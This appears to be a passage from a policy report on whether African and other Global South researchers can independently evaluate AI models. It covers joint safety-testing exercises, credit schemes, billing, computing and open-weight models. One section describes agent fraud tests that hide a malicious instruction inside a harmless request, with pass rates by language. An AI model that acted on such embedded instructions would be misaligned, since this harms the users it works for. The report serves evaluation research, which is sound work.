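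Judging an agent is harder than judging a single answer because the judge has to follow every step the agent took, but the organisers' choices probably also contributed to the rise in disagreement. The smaller judge supports only English, according to its developer. In the earlier multilingual exercise, according to Japan's institute, human reviewers could see the automated verdict while they worked, which may have led them to agree with it. After feedback on this, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main sheet, so some of the rise may be disagreement that the earlier set-up had hidden.

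### What Kenya could not do from its position

Kenya's ten tasks covered fraud, including phishing and impersonation. They made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks and were the only set written for the exercise; the other seven came from published benchmarks. This is a real contribution, since a member with local knowledge decided what some of the tests should cover. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks along with the rest, and people and models scored them under the common rules.

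One Kiswahili result shows why it matters who can rerun a test. Thirteen fraud tasks paired a harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction. One model passed all 13 in Kiswahili, and the other passed none. In English, neither model passed more than 31% of such tasks, according to figures from Japan's institute. It would be strange for a model to do so much better in Kiswahili than in English on the same tasks. A translation error may have stopped the hidden instructions from working, or the Kenyan and Japanese reviewers may have applied the rules differently.

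The exercise ran each model only once per language, so the scores can't settle this. Someone with access to the model and the testing software could repeat 13 tasks and read the logs in an afternoon. The report doesn't record that Kenya had such access.

France's institute noticed that the automated judge had to determine whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. It wrote instructions without that step and tried them on a model it hosted itself. South Korea varied the size of the models and a setting that controls how random their answers are. Kenya recommended adapting the automated judges to Swahili, which seems sensible given their error rates, but the report records no test of this.

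### Power, access, adequacy and independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give an institution authority over it. They examine evaluations under four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over a shared evaluation consists of authority over its design and authority over its infrastructure. Authority over design means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. It can be partial, as when a member contributes tasks under rules set by someone else. Authority over infrastructure means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs. An institution can have one kind of authority without the other. For example, a Kenyan team might design a test but depend on OpenAI's credits to run it. The EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity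 tests in the agent exercise but has no recorded role in designing them.

Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as eligibility, duration and renewal. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. An independent evaluator can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue the work, all without approval from a developer or lead institution.

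The paper compares its cases with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation by an outside party. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended prompts, and should ideally see the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore and to repeat tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Adan and colleagues ask whether a given evaluator could get these conditions in the first place and keep them.

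The paper gives Kenya a mixed assessment for the agent exercise. Kenya had some authority over design because it wrote tasks, but it didn't lead any part of the exercise or set the scoring. The paper found no record that Kenya had authority over infrastructure, or of how long its access lasted. Kenya's tasks made the test more relevant to the region, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili. Kenyan staff co-authored the report, although it mentions no right for Kenya to rerun the tests. Overall, the paper rates Kenya's independence as "minimal" in this exercise and "none" in the multilingual one.

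The paper classifies both as "extractive collaboration", which seems too harsh for the agent exercise. Kenyan staff received credit, and a Kenyan reading of an answer overruled the automated one, whereas the term suggests that the leads took something from Kenya and kept the benefit. The paper applies the label to any case in which African participants had at most partial authority over design and none over infrastructure, whatever the partners intended or gained.

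### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues assess 12 evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's two exercises. The table gives the paper's ratings of each project and the source of its resources.

| Project | Resources | Authority over design | Authority over infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint exercise | Singapore's platform | External | External | None |
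| Agent joint exercise | Lead institutes' platforms | Partial | External | Minimal |
| *Africa Health Check* | Not described | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | One graphics card in Spain | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | OpenAI credits | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits | African-led | External | Partial |
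| IrokoBench | Five short-term sources | African-led | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM | Microsoft credits | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI speech study | Hewlett Foundation grant | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | University computers and paid cloud services | African-led | African-led | High |
| Kenyan critique of HealthBench | Public documents | African-led | None used | Critique only (no models run) |
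| Rwandan review of AI in universities | Published studies | African-led | None used | Analysis only (no models run) |

The Barcelona study shows that scarce computing doesn't explain every case. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain used them to test a model that reads fetal scans. The project ran on one ordinary graphics card. Ten people from African institutions are co-authors, but the paper credits them with collecting images and not with design or analysis. More hardware would not have given the hospitals a larger role. They would have needed a say in the study's design and staff with the skills and time to analyse the data.

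IrokoBench, the test of 17 African languages, had the most scattered support. It drew on the Lacuna Fund, computing credits from Oracle, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a Google academic programme for Gemma models, and a grant from Cohere's research arm. So OpenAI's programme does reach African projects, at least well-connected ones. But each source was temporary and had its own application. A project that needed all five, with an independent 70% chance of winning each, would get them all only about one time in six.

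None of the 12 projects documents having all three of computing, permanent staff and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute comes closest, with a team and a mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record. A team that wins a grant to test one model may therefore have no money to test the next.

Only two projects rated "high" for independence, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and the other, SAfriSenti, by a South African team. Sunbird studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours of computing time on high-end processors. The SAfriSenti team collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages and adapted existing models to judge whether each was positive or negative. It had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets, so independence doesn't always require a large budget.

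However, neither team tested a closed frontier model. Sunbird trained its own models, and the SAfriSenti team used models that it could adapt on its own machines, so no developer could end the work by closing an account. The two projects show that African institutions can run independent evaluations, but not how to run them on closed frontier models, which are the main focus of this kind of safety research.

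### How much the ratings prove

Adan and colleagues stress that authority over design alone never gave a project more than partial independence. They acknowledge that their definitions partly produce the link between infrastructure and independence, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The paper's appendix also defines "partial" independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that others can withdraw, so a project with authority over design alone could hardly have received a higher rating.

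The ratings are therefore more useful as a description than as a test of a theory. They show that four of the eight African-led projects depended on resources that a company could withdraw, and on what terms it could do so.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. The paper's rule is that credits from a provider count as partial authority over infrastructure, and it gives that rating to InkubaLM, which ran on Microsoft credits. But it rates Uhura and AfroBench "external", even though they also relied on credits. The difference may be that both tested other companies' models, whereas the InkubaLM team tested its own. If the rule applied to all three, Uhura and AfroBench would move to a more favourable category, but their independence would probably still be partial.

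The paper also doesn't compare these projects with similar ones elsewhere. A professor in Ohio who tests Claude with donated credits also depends on a company that can withdraw them, and would presumably get the same "partial" rating as the Uhura team. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, but the paper acknowledges that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Until the planned study of evaluators in richer countries is done, the 12 projects can't show how much of the dependence is specific to Africa.

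Comparison with richer countries in the joint exercises weakens the idea that Kenya's poverty explains its role. Neither Canada nor Japan lacks computers, yet Canada has no documented model run in any of the exercises, and Japan, which ran its own tests in the multilingual exercise, has none recorded in the agent exercise. Canada's work was close to Kenya's: it translated, judged answers and wrote analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Kenya does differ from Australia, France and South Korea, the other three members that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, because all three ran models.

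All of this comes from documents, which may not mention every role. Kenya's staff could have run a model to try out their tasks without anyone thinking it worth recording. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* names Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of the agent exercise, but the exercise's own report names only Singapore and the United Kingdom. Since official accounts differ even about the leaders, they are weak evidence of what a small team in Nairobi did or didn't do.

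Adan and colleagues also observe that the automated judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. This is true of Kiswahili in the agent exercise. Telugu and Hindi fit the pattern less well, because India isn't a member of the network and so had no role. The pattern was absent from the multilingual exercise, where the judge was least reliable in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leads, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the lowest disagreement. Japan's authority as a lead did put it in a position to investigate the unreliable judge.

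### The case for dividing the work

Members may simply have agreed to specialise. The exercises were meant to compare languages, which is easiest if one institute runs every test with the same software and settings. If ten institutes each ran their own tests, a gap between the Kiswahili and French results might come from a difference in set-up. Singapore already had the platform, while Kenya had people who could tell whether a Kiswahili answer was harmful. The report on the agent exercise says that members split the cybersecurity analysis "for efficient division of resources".

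Specialists also influence the results. Kenya's reviewers decided which Kiswahili answers were acceptable, and those decisions produced the published scores. These evaluations leave considerable room for judgement. Canada's staff, for example, translated prompts into the Hong Kong dialect of Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. Someone in Hong Kong might have judged the same answers differently.

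The cost of running the multilingual tests probably did not keep Kenya out. At the prices in the earlier example of a new frontier model, running the 699 prompts in Kiswahili would cost about $12, and the exercise used open-weight models, which are usually cheaper. Agent tests cost more because each task involves many steps, but there were only 156 tasks. These low costs make specialisation by agreement more plausible, and they also mean that the network would save very little by leaving Kenya out of the testing.

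The argument for specialising gets weaker each time the same member does the same job. Staff learn to run evaluations by running them, so a team that only reads answers will still need a partner to run the tests next year. An agreement can also reflect what the weaker party thought it could ask for. The network could clear this up by publishing which members asked to run tests and how those requests were handled. If Kenya never asked, the division of work looks much more like a choice.

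### What the exercises left behind

Researchers outside the network benefit most clearly from the multilingual exercise, because the organisers published its data and measures on Moonshot. The testing software is open source, and anyone can download the two models. A lecturer in Nairobi could rerun the Kiswahili prompts, or try them on a newer model, without asking any of the institutes. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat that evaluation, but Kenya hardly needs one because the data is public. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat exactly, because the published report doesn't name its models.

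None of the exercises gave Kenya documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one. The organisers wanted to improve methods and deliberately chose models that were easy to get. Even a very successful exercise of this kind would therefore leave a researcher in Nairobi without the access that only developers can give.

The benefits within Kenya may also have reached few people. The reports on both exercises list the same four Kenyan contributors. Australia drew on five outside organisations for the agent exercise, including an institute at the University of New South Wales and two security companies. Adan and colleagues count 14 Australian authors. If Kenya's institute brought in university researchers, as Australia did, more people would learn how to test agents and would meet staff at the larger institutes. Some of those staff could become the contacts that Kenyan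 researchers often lack.

Membership also gives Kenya a say in the network's guidance for other evaluators, the first of which was completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. This influence could matter more than ten tasks, because a rule that evaluators must check automated judges in every language they test would affect far more evaluations than Kenya could run. Adan and colleagues warn that well-resourced organisations have written most standards so far and may assume that everyone else has the same resources.

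They recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including its scoring. But if ten members each led a part with its own measures, the results would be hard to compare, and a small institute might spend most of its time on coordination. Direct access is much easier to provide. The lead institute could run every test once for comparison, then let each member rerun the tests in its own languages, change the judge's instructions and publish what it finds.

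The United Kingdom could propose this for the next exercise, since its technology ministry, DSIT, has announced that it now coordinates the network. The 13 Kiswahili fraud tasks would be a good start. Kenya's staff could rerun them, read the logs and check whether the model was really safer in Kiswahili than in English.

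## Credits, local payment, computing grants and open-weight models

Joint testing has mainly helped the staff of a few government institutes. University researchers are more likely to benefit from donated credits, billing in their own currency or computing grants. With open-weight models, they can also do some kinds of research without dealing with a closed model's developer.

### What became of OpenAI Academy's million dollars

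In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced OpenAI Academy, a programme for developers and organisations using AI to solve problems in their communities, starting in low- and middle-income countries. It offered training, contests and "an initial $1 million in API credits". Credits solve the payment problem for recipients. But OpenAI designed the programme for people who build applications, so a team that wanted to test whether a model would give fraud advice in Bengali was not an obvious candidate.

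A million dollars was also a small sum for the purpose. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had not said how many people would receive credits or which countries were eligible, and counted about 137 low- and middle-income countries. Split equally among them, the money would have come to about $7,300 per country, enough for seven grants of the size OpenAI gives safety researchers. Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing, its 2026 partnership on software security, were worth up to 100 times as much as the Academy's.

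Within six months, in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) relaunched the Academy for a different audience, as a free website offering teachers, students, job-seekers, small businesses and others courses and events on using AI. The partners it named were American, including Miami Dade College and Goodwill, though it planned partnerships in Asia and Latin America. OpenAI did not mention credits in the announcement. In early 2026, it was advertising Academy sessions mainly for schools and workplaces, such as one on setting up a school district's workspace.

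In June 2025, OpenAI gave new credits to 11 Indian nonprofits, which brought the total under its AI for Impact Accelerator to $150,000, according to IANS's *OpenAI expands its global AI for impact programme in India*. The accelerator was by then part of the Academy. Even if all this money came from the original $1 million, it is only 15% of that sum, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of the rest.

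The Indian recipients build services. *OpenAI to provide fresh API credits to 11 Indian non-profit organisations* (Aryan, 2025) mentions Noora Health, which sends health information to patients' families, and Digital Green, which automates advice for farmers. Their staff may well notice when a model gives bad advice in Hindi, but they received credits to build a service, not to measure and publish its failures. OpenAI has also provided $500,000 for a research collaboration with the Indian engineering institute IIT Madras, but describes the subject as AI and learning.

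OpenAI's most lasting contribution from the launch may be its translation of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, into 14 languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. It paid professional translators and published their work, so researchers can still run the test on any model after their credits expire. MMLU doesn't measure safety, but a developer could also pay native speakers to write harmful requests to test safety, and publish them.

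VentureBeat expected critics to object that the credits would make poorer countries dependent on an American company, and replied that recipients could use other companies' models too. This is a fair answer for someone building an app, but safety researchers who get credits only from OpenAI will mostly test OpenAI's models, even if a rival's model is more dangerous.

### Grants that expire after a year

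Under OpenAI's terms, credits normally expire a year after purchase or issue, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* rules out extensions for both purchased and donated credits. Anthropic's purchased credits also expire after a year and cannot be extended, according to its *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* OpenAI credits bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 expire after 180 days, probably because Japanese law regulates prepaid balances that last more than six months.

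A one-year limit on credits leaves little time for a study that needs new prompts. Suppose a team in Dhaka receives $1,000 in credits in January. If ethics approval takes until April, recruiting native speakers until June, and writing and checking the prompts until October, the team has three months left for testing. It can't spend the credits on a model released the following February. The team could instead apply once its prompts are ready, but would then wait months for a decision.

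Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) recommend that developers support long-term work, such as monitoring, as well as single projects, and that they set rate limits high enough for automated tests. The Mozilla Foundation supported their report, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. A developer could support long-term work at little extra cost by paying a $1,000 grant in four annual installments. At the example prices used earlier, each $250 installment would cover one run of 10,000 Bengali prompts, but not the automated judge.

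Expiry dates presumably limit how much unused credit a company has outstanding and let it recover credits that people forget. The company could achieve both by starting the one-year period when the researcher first uses the credits and setting a deadline for that first use.

### Paying in local currency

Billing in local currency helps when a researcher has enough money but her bank can't or won't supply dollars. Developers have introduced it for chat subscriptions much faster than for the API.

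In August 2025, OpenAI began charging Indian ChatGPT subscribers in rupees and accepting UPI, India's instant payment system (Mukesh, 2025, *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted*). By June 2026, OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* listed 68 currencies, including the Bangladeshi taka, Nigerian naira and Tanzanian shilling, but not the Kenyan shilling, Ghanaian cedi or Ethiopian birr. By August, OpenAI had added local payment apps in the Philippines and Vietnam, but it still sold API credits only in US dollars.

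| Date | Where | Change | Can it pay for API use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Nigeria, Egypt and six other countries | Amazon Web Services accepts local currency | Uncertain for models made by other companies |
| August 2025 | India | ChatGPT subscriptions in rupees and by UPI | No |
| By June 2026 | Countries using 68 currencies | ChatGPT subscriptions in local currency | No |
| July 2026 | India | Claude subscriptions in rupees | Indirectly, through credits included in some plans |
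| By August 2026 | Philippines, Vietnam | GCash and MoMo for ChatGPT subscriptions | No |

The Claude plans may offer Indian researchers a way around the dollar requirement. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced rupee prices starting at ₹2,000 a month for Claude Pro and ₹11,999 for Claude Max, according to Deccan Chronicle. Max subscribers also get monthly API credits, which they can claim and use without adding a payment method. A researcher could therefore pay for API tests in rupees, but she would have to buy a chat subscription she might not need, and unused credits would expire at the end of each billing cycle.

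Local billing doesn't necessarily make a product cheaper. The State of AI, citing TechCrunch, put the rupee price of Claude Max at about $125, compared with $100 in the United States. India's 18% tax on such services explains most of the difference. OpenAI did create a cheaper tier of its chat product, ChatGPT Go, which it first offered only in India. At least one developer is therefore willing to charge less for chat in a poorer market.

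A lower API price for poorer countries would be easy to abuse, because a company in California could send its traffic through an account in Lagos. A developer could prevent this by limiting the discount to approved researchers and capping their use. The discount would then be much like a grant, and the developer would likewise have to decide who counts as a researcher.

Cloud companies resell some frontier models, so the payment methods they accept also affect access. In January 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began accepting eight more currencies, including the naira and the Egyptian pound, citing local limits on foreign-currency spending as one reason (AWS, 2025). AWS sells Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service but may bill for other companies' models separately, so it is unclear whether a lecturer in Lagos could pay for Claude in naira. AWS also restricted naira payments to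 credit cards, so people with only a debit card were excluded if AWS meant this literally.

Even if naira payment works, the lecturer will still pay more when the naira falls if AWS sets its prices in dollars and converts them. TechCabal's *Competition in the clouds* (2025) reported that the naira's fall and other economic pressures had more than doubled Nigerian companies' cloud costs since 2023.

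Universities could also buy access for their researchers. Anthropic invoices some organisations monthly, so a university with such an arrangement could pay one bill and set separate budgets for its researchers, none of whom would need a personal card. But the finance office would have to accept a variable bill in dollars, and the university's bank could run short of dollars, as the lecturer's bank did. People outside universities would not benefit.

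### The 5% figure for African computing

In a guest post published by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*, Tsado and Lee (2024) make the common claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. People often attribute the figure to UNDP itself, as in Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which works to expand computing in Africa, and Lee founded Zindi, a large network of African data scientists.

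The figure comes from usage data on 11,000 Zindi members. About 1% had graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) in their own offices. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, typically with credits or investors' money. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. The post counts only the first two groups, about 550 people, as having access.

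This is useful evidence about Zindi's members, but they are not a representative sample of African researchers. Zindi is open to students and hobbyists, some of whom may not need more than Colab, and the data leave out university staff who never joined. The 5% did not necessarily have everything they needed, since most of those renting GPUs could afford only about $1,000 a month. World Economic Forum (2025) repeats the figure as the share of "AI innovators" with "reliable access to advanced compute", which changes both the group and the standard of access.

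The World Economic Forum also puts unmet demand for model training at 7 million GPU hours over three years. About 270 GPUs running continuously would supply that. This is expensive for one university but modest for a government or a large donor.

A lack of computing power doesn't stop most people from testing closed models. A lecturer who tests Claude through the API needs no hardware beyond a laptop. Many of Zindi's 95% could run such a test if they could pay for it. They need GPUs to train models or to run large open-weight ones.

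### Cloud credits, local machines and public funders

Tsado and Lee compare two ways to spend $1 million on computing. In the cloud, it would support ten start-ups for two years, each using an Nvidia A100 GPU for five hours a day. The same money spent on GPUs installed in Africa would support 50% more start-ups for at least five years, with twice the daily use. On those figures, local machines would provide at least 7.5 times as much computing.

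The comparison is difficult to check because the prices seem too high for single GPUs. The post's monthly costs work out at $17 an hour in one example and $33 in another, while a single A100 rented for less than $5 an hour in 2024. The prices may be for servers with eight GPUs. If the comparison is for single GPUs, $1 million at $4 an hour would buy 250,000 hours in the cloud, nearly as many as the post's estimate of 274,000 for local machines.

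Tsado and Lee also object to cloud credits for reasons other than price. They report that African users rarely get newer GPUs, often have to wait until Americans have finished, and use up their credits within months. With local machines, people would also learn to install and manage the hardware. But the machines need power, cooling and repairs for years, and Tsado and Lee acknowledge that the risks have deterred donors.

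Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) has focused more on people and institutions. In 2020 it started AI4D Africa with Sweden's aid agency, a four-year, C$20 million programme for research, training and policy work, and it later continued AI4D with Britain. IDRC also helped found the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets and was one of the five sources behind IrokoBench, the test of 17 African languages. Such funding can pay for native speakers' time, which API credits cannot, but it doesn't exempt a researcher from Anthropic's usage policy or provide access to an unreleased model.

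In March 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for computing, datasets, training and other work. By early 2026 the mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs to companies, universities and students, at a subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour, according to officials. The government chose Sarvam, the Indian company behind the Sarvam 105B model mentioned earlier, to build models with this computing power.

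Indian safety researchers can also benefit if their applications for GPUs succeed. But the scheme doesn't cover researchers in Bangladesh or Nepal, and those countries are unlikely to be able to afford one of the same size. India's scheme also doesn't reduce the price of a closed model's API.

### What researchers can do with open-weight models

An open-weight model doesn't change unless the researcher changes it. She can record the exact version and settings, repeat a test two years later, and let someone in another country do the same. The developer can't close her account or retire the model halfway through a study.

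She can also study the model's internals. For example, if a model answers a harmful request in Hausa but refuses it in English, she could compare the activity in its layers in the two cases to find out why. She could then adjust that activity or train the model on more Hausa refusals, and try the Hausa request again.

Hardware is the main obstacle. Models often use two bytes of memory per parameter, although compression can reduce this to about half a byte. The table gives the approximate memory needed for the parameters alone.

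| Model | Parameters | Uncompressed, two bytes each | Compressed, half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues' safety filter | 270 million | 0.5 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

A good laptop can run the first two when compressed, and one high-end GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the third without compression. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, needs a server with several such GPUs even when compressed, and some newer models are larger. Compression can change a model's answers, so a team should compare the compressed and full versions on a sample before reporting a refusal rate.

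Renting GPUs makes the large models affordable for short tests. If eight GPUs cost ₹65 an hour each and together produced 1,000 tokens a second, generating the 5 million output tokens in the earlier English example would take about 83 minutes and cost roughly $8. Setting up the software would probably take longer than the test. Researchers who want to study a model's internals can use the National Deep Inference Facility, based at Northeastern University in the United States, which runs experiments on large open-weight models remotely.

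Researchers can also pay a hosting company for API access to an open-weight model. This needs little hardware but requires an account and a working card. If one host closes their account, they can move to another, though they should check that it runs the same version of the model.

### Whether open-weight models can replace closed ones

A researcher in Nairobi could reasonably decide to do without closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If that is still roughly right, she can study most new capabilities after a short wait, with better tools and without needing permission. The estimate is a year old, and it covers general ability, so the delay could be longer for a particular skill or language.

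A researcher who uses open-weight models may also be testing the models that matter most locally. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a national programme, released a version of its SEA-LION model based on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. AfriqueQwen, which Azime and colleagues tested in African languages, is also adapted from Qwen. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek was two to four times as widely used in Africa as in other regions. The estimate includes people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot, so it doesn't show how many organisations run the model themselves. But if a clinic or bank builds on one of these models, testing that model gives direct evidence about what its customers will use.

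Open-weight results are much weaker evidence about closed models. In Azime and colleagues' test, Google's open-weight Gemma and closed Gemini had similar safety scores in English but differed widely in African languages. A researcher who used Gemma as a stand-in would have greatly overestimated how unsafe Gemini was in those languages, and with another pair of models could just as easily underestimate the danger.

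A closed product also has safeguards outside the model. Its developer may add hidden instructions, filter requests and answers, and watch accounts for repeated abuse. Researchers can't use an open-weight model to study these safeguards, such as whether ChatGPT's filters recognise a threat in Wolof, or to find out what ChatGPT tells its many users in India.

A three-month lag can also matter. For the most dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in widely used software, the period before open-weight models catch up is when a developer most needs to know whether its safeguards work. Researchers also depend on companies continuing to release open weights, which no company has promised to do forever.

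Open-weight models can replace closed models in research on methods, internal mechanisms and the models that local organisations run. Claims about a closed product still require access to it, and open-weight models mainly reduce how much is needed. A team in Dhaka could develop its prompts and check its automated judge on an open-weight model at almost no cost, then send 500 prompts to the closed model for $10, provided that the payment goes through.

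### An independent body to allocate access

Harrington and Vermeulen propose that an independent body should vet researchers, allocate subsidised credits and authorise privileged access to models, data and documents, instead of leaving these decisions to developers. From interviews and a review of six developers, they found that control over access lets a company favour research that suits its priorities or threatens it less.

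They suggest several possible hosts. The US National Science Foundation could do it, since it already distributes computing through the NAIRR pilot, a national programme of AI resources for researchers. The European Union's AI Office has relevant expertise but would need more staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute is another candidate. The industry could also fund its own organisation. They also cite a milder version from Liang and colleagues, in which a review board would recommend proposals but developers would make the final decision.

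The milder version would be easier to start, but developers could also ignore it more easily. When Harrington and Vermeulen wrote, the British institute had been unable to access some models before release despite companies' voluntary commitments. They therefore suggest that governments may have to require access by law. The closest precedent is Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from large online platforms. A platform can object only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

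Independence from developers wouldn't by itself help researchers in the Global South. All the public bodies the report names are American, British or European, and their governments may expect them to serve their own researchers first. NAIRR, for example, is for researchers based in the United States. Relevant EU law also defines researchers by affiliation with a research organisation, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this can exclude people at organisations that also do advocacy. A volunteer at Masakhane could fail that test, as she fails OpenAI's. The body would need an explicit rule admitting foreign applicants, and probably some reviewers from their regions.

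A new body could also be slow, especially if it had to find experts in every language and subject. Harrington and Vermeulen also identify the risk that a developer might give researchers a slightly different model from the one it sells. They therefore recommend using the ordinary API or public product to test how a released model behaves, and reserving special access for research that needs it.

For research on model internals, the report describes a method by Trask and colleagues that could work well over long distances. The researcher writes her code using a mock system and mock data, the developer runs it on the real model, and she downloads the results. A team in Dhaka would still have to trust the developer to run the right code on the right model.

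### Vouching by regional organisations

Regional organisations could do some of this work sooner. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a proposal by Longpre and colleagues in which a developer gives API keys to several organisations, and each one decides who in its network may use its key and takes responsibility for misuse. In Africa, the Deep Learning Indaba, Masakhane or the ILINA Program could take this role for researchers they already know. Universities or national safety institutes could do it elsewhere.

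If Masakhane received $50,000 in credits, a volunteer who works at a bank could show her past contributions to its datasets and apply for $1,000, perhaps in French or Swahili. Someone who knew the language could judge her proposal. She wouldn't need a university address, a payment card or a contact at Anthropic. Masakhane could also confirm to the developer that she was likely to send many harmful prompts and explain why, so the process of getting an exemption from the usage policy could start outside the company.

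Part of this seems possible now, because Anthropic already lets research programmes share credits. OpenAI would have to make an exception to its rule against transferring them. Both companies would still have to agree on what happens when someone breaks the rules.

The plan is most likely to fail because of that agreement. If each of 50 researchers had a 2% chance per year of triggering a suspension, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 64%. With a single shared account, one person's mistake could stop everyone's research. Each researcher would need a separate key and spending limit, and the developer would have to suspend individual keys rather than the whole account. A volunteer network is also poorly suited to accept legal liability for strangers, so the developer should limit the network's responsibility to checking identities and reporting problems.

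A regional organisation might favour insiders, such as its founders' students, English speakers or members in Nairobi and Lagos, and leave a researcher in Niamey no better off. It might also hesitate to criticise a company that pays its staff. Having several organisations per region, with published criteria and an outside appeal, would reduce these risks. The developer would have to pay for the administration as well as the credits, because volunteers can't review hundreds of proposals in their spare time.

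### Publishing acceptances by country

Acceptance figures by country would let outsiders check whether any of these changes worked. Developers hold the records, so they would have to supply the figures. OpenAI's map of sign-ups for its academic programme suggests the extra work would be small. An independent body could later collect the figures from all the companies in one format.

Developers can already broaden who tests their models when a gap in participation becomes visible. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers of GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. Harrington and Vermeulen report that it then recruited more widely through a red-teaming network. A company can therefore describe such a gap without disclosing anything dangerous, though publishing it may not have caused the wider recruitment.

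Country figures could be misleading. If the company used the institution's address, a Kenyan professor working in Boston would count as American and a visiting American in Nairobi would count as Kenyan. A company could also improve its figures by giving many tiny grants, or by favouring applicants who added a partner in Kampala at the last minute. It should therefore publish the value of grants as well as their number, and state whose address it counted.
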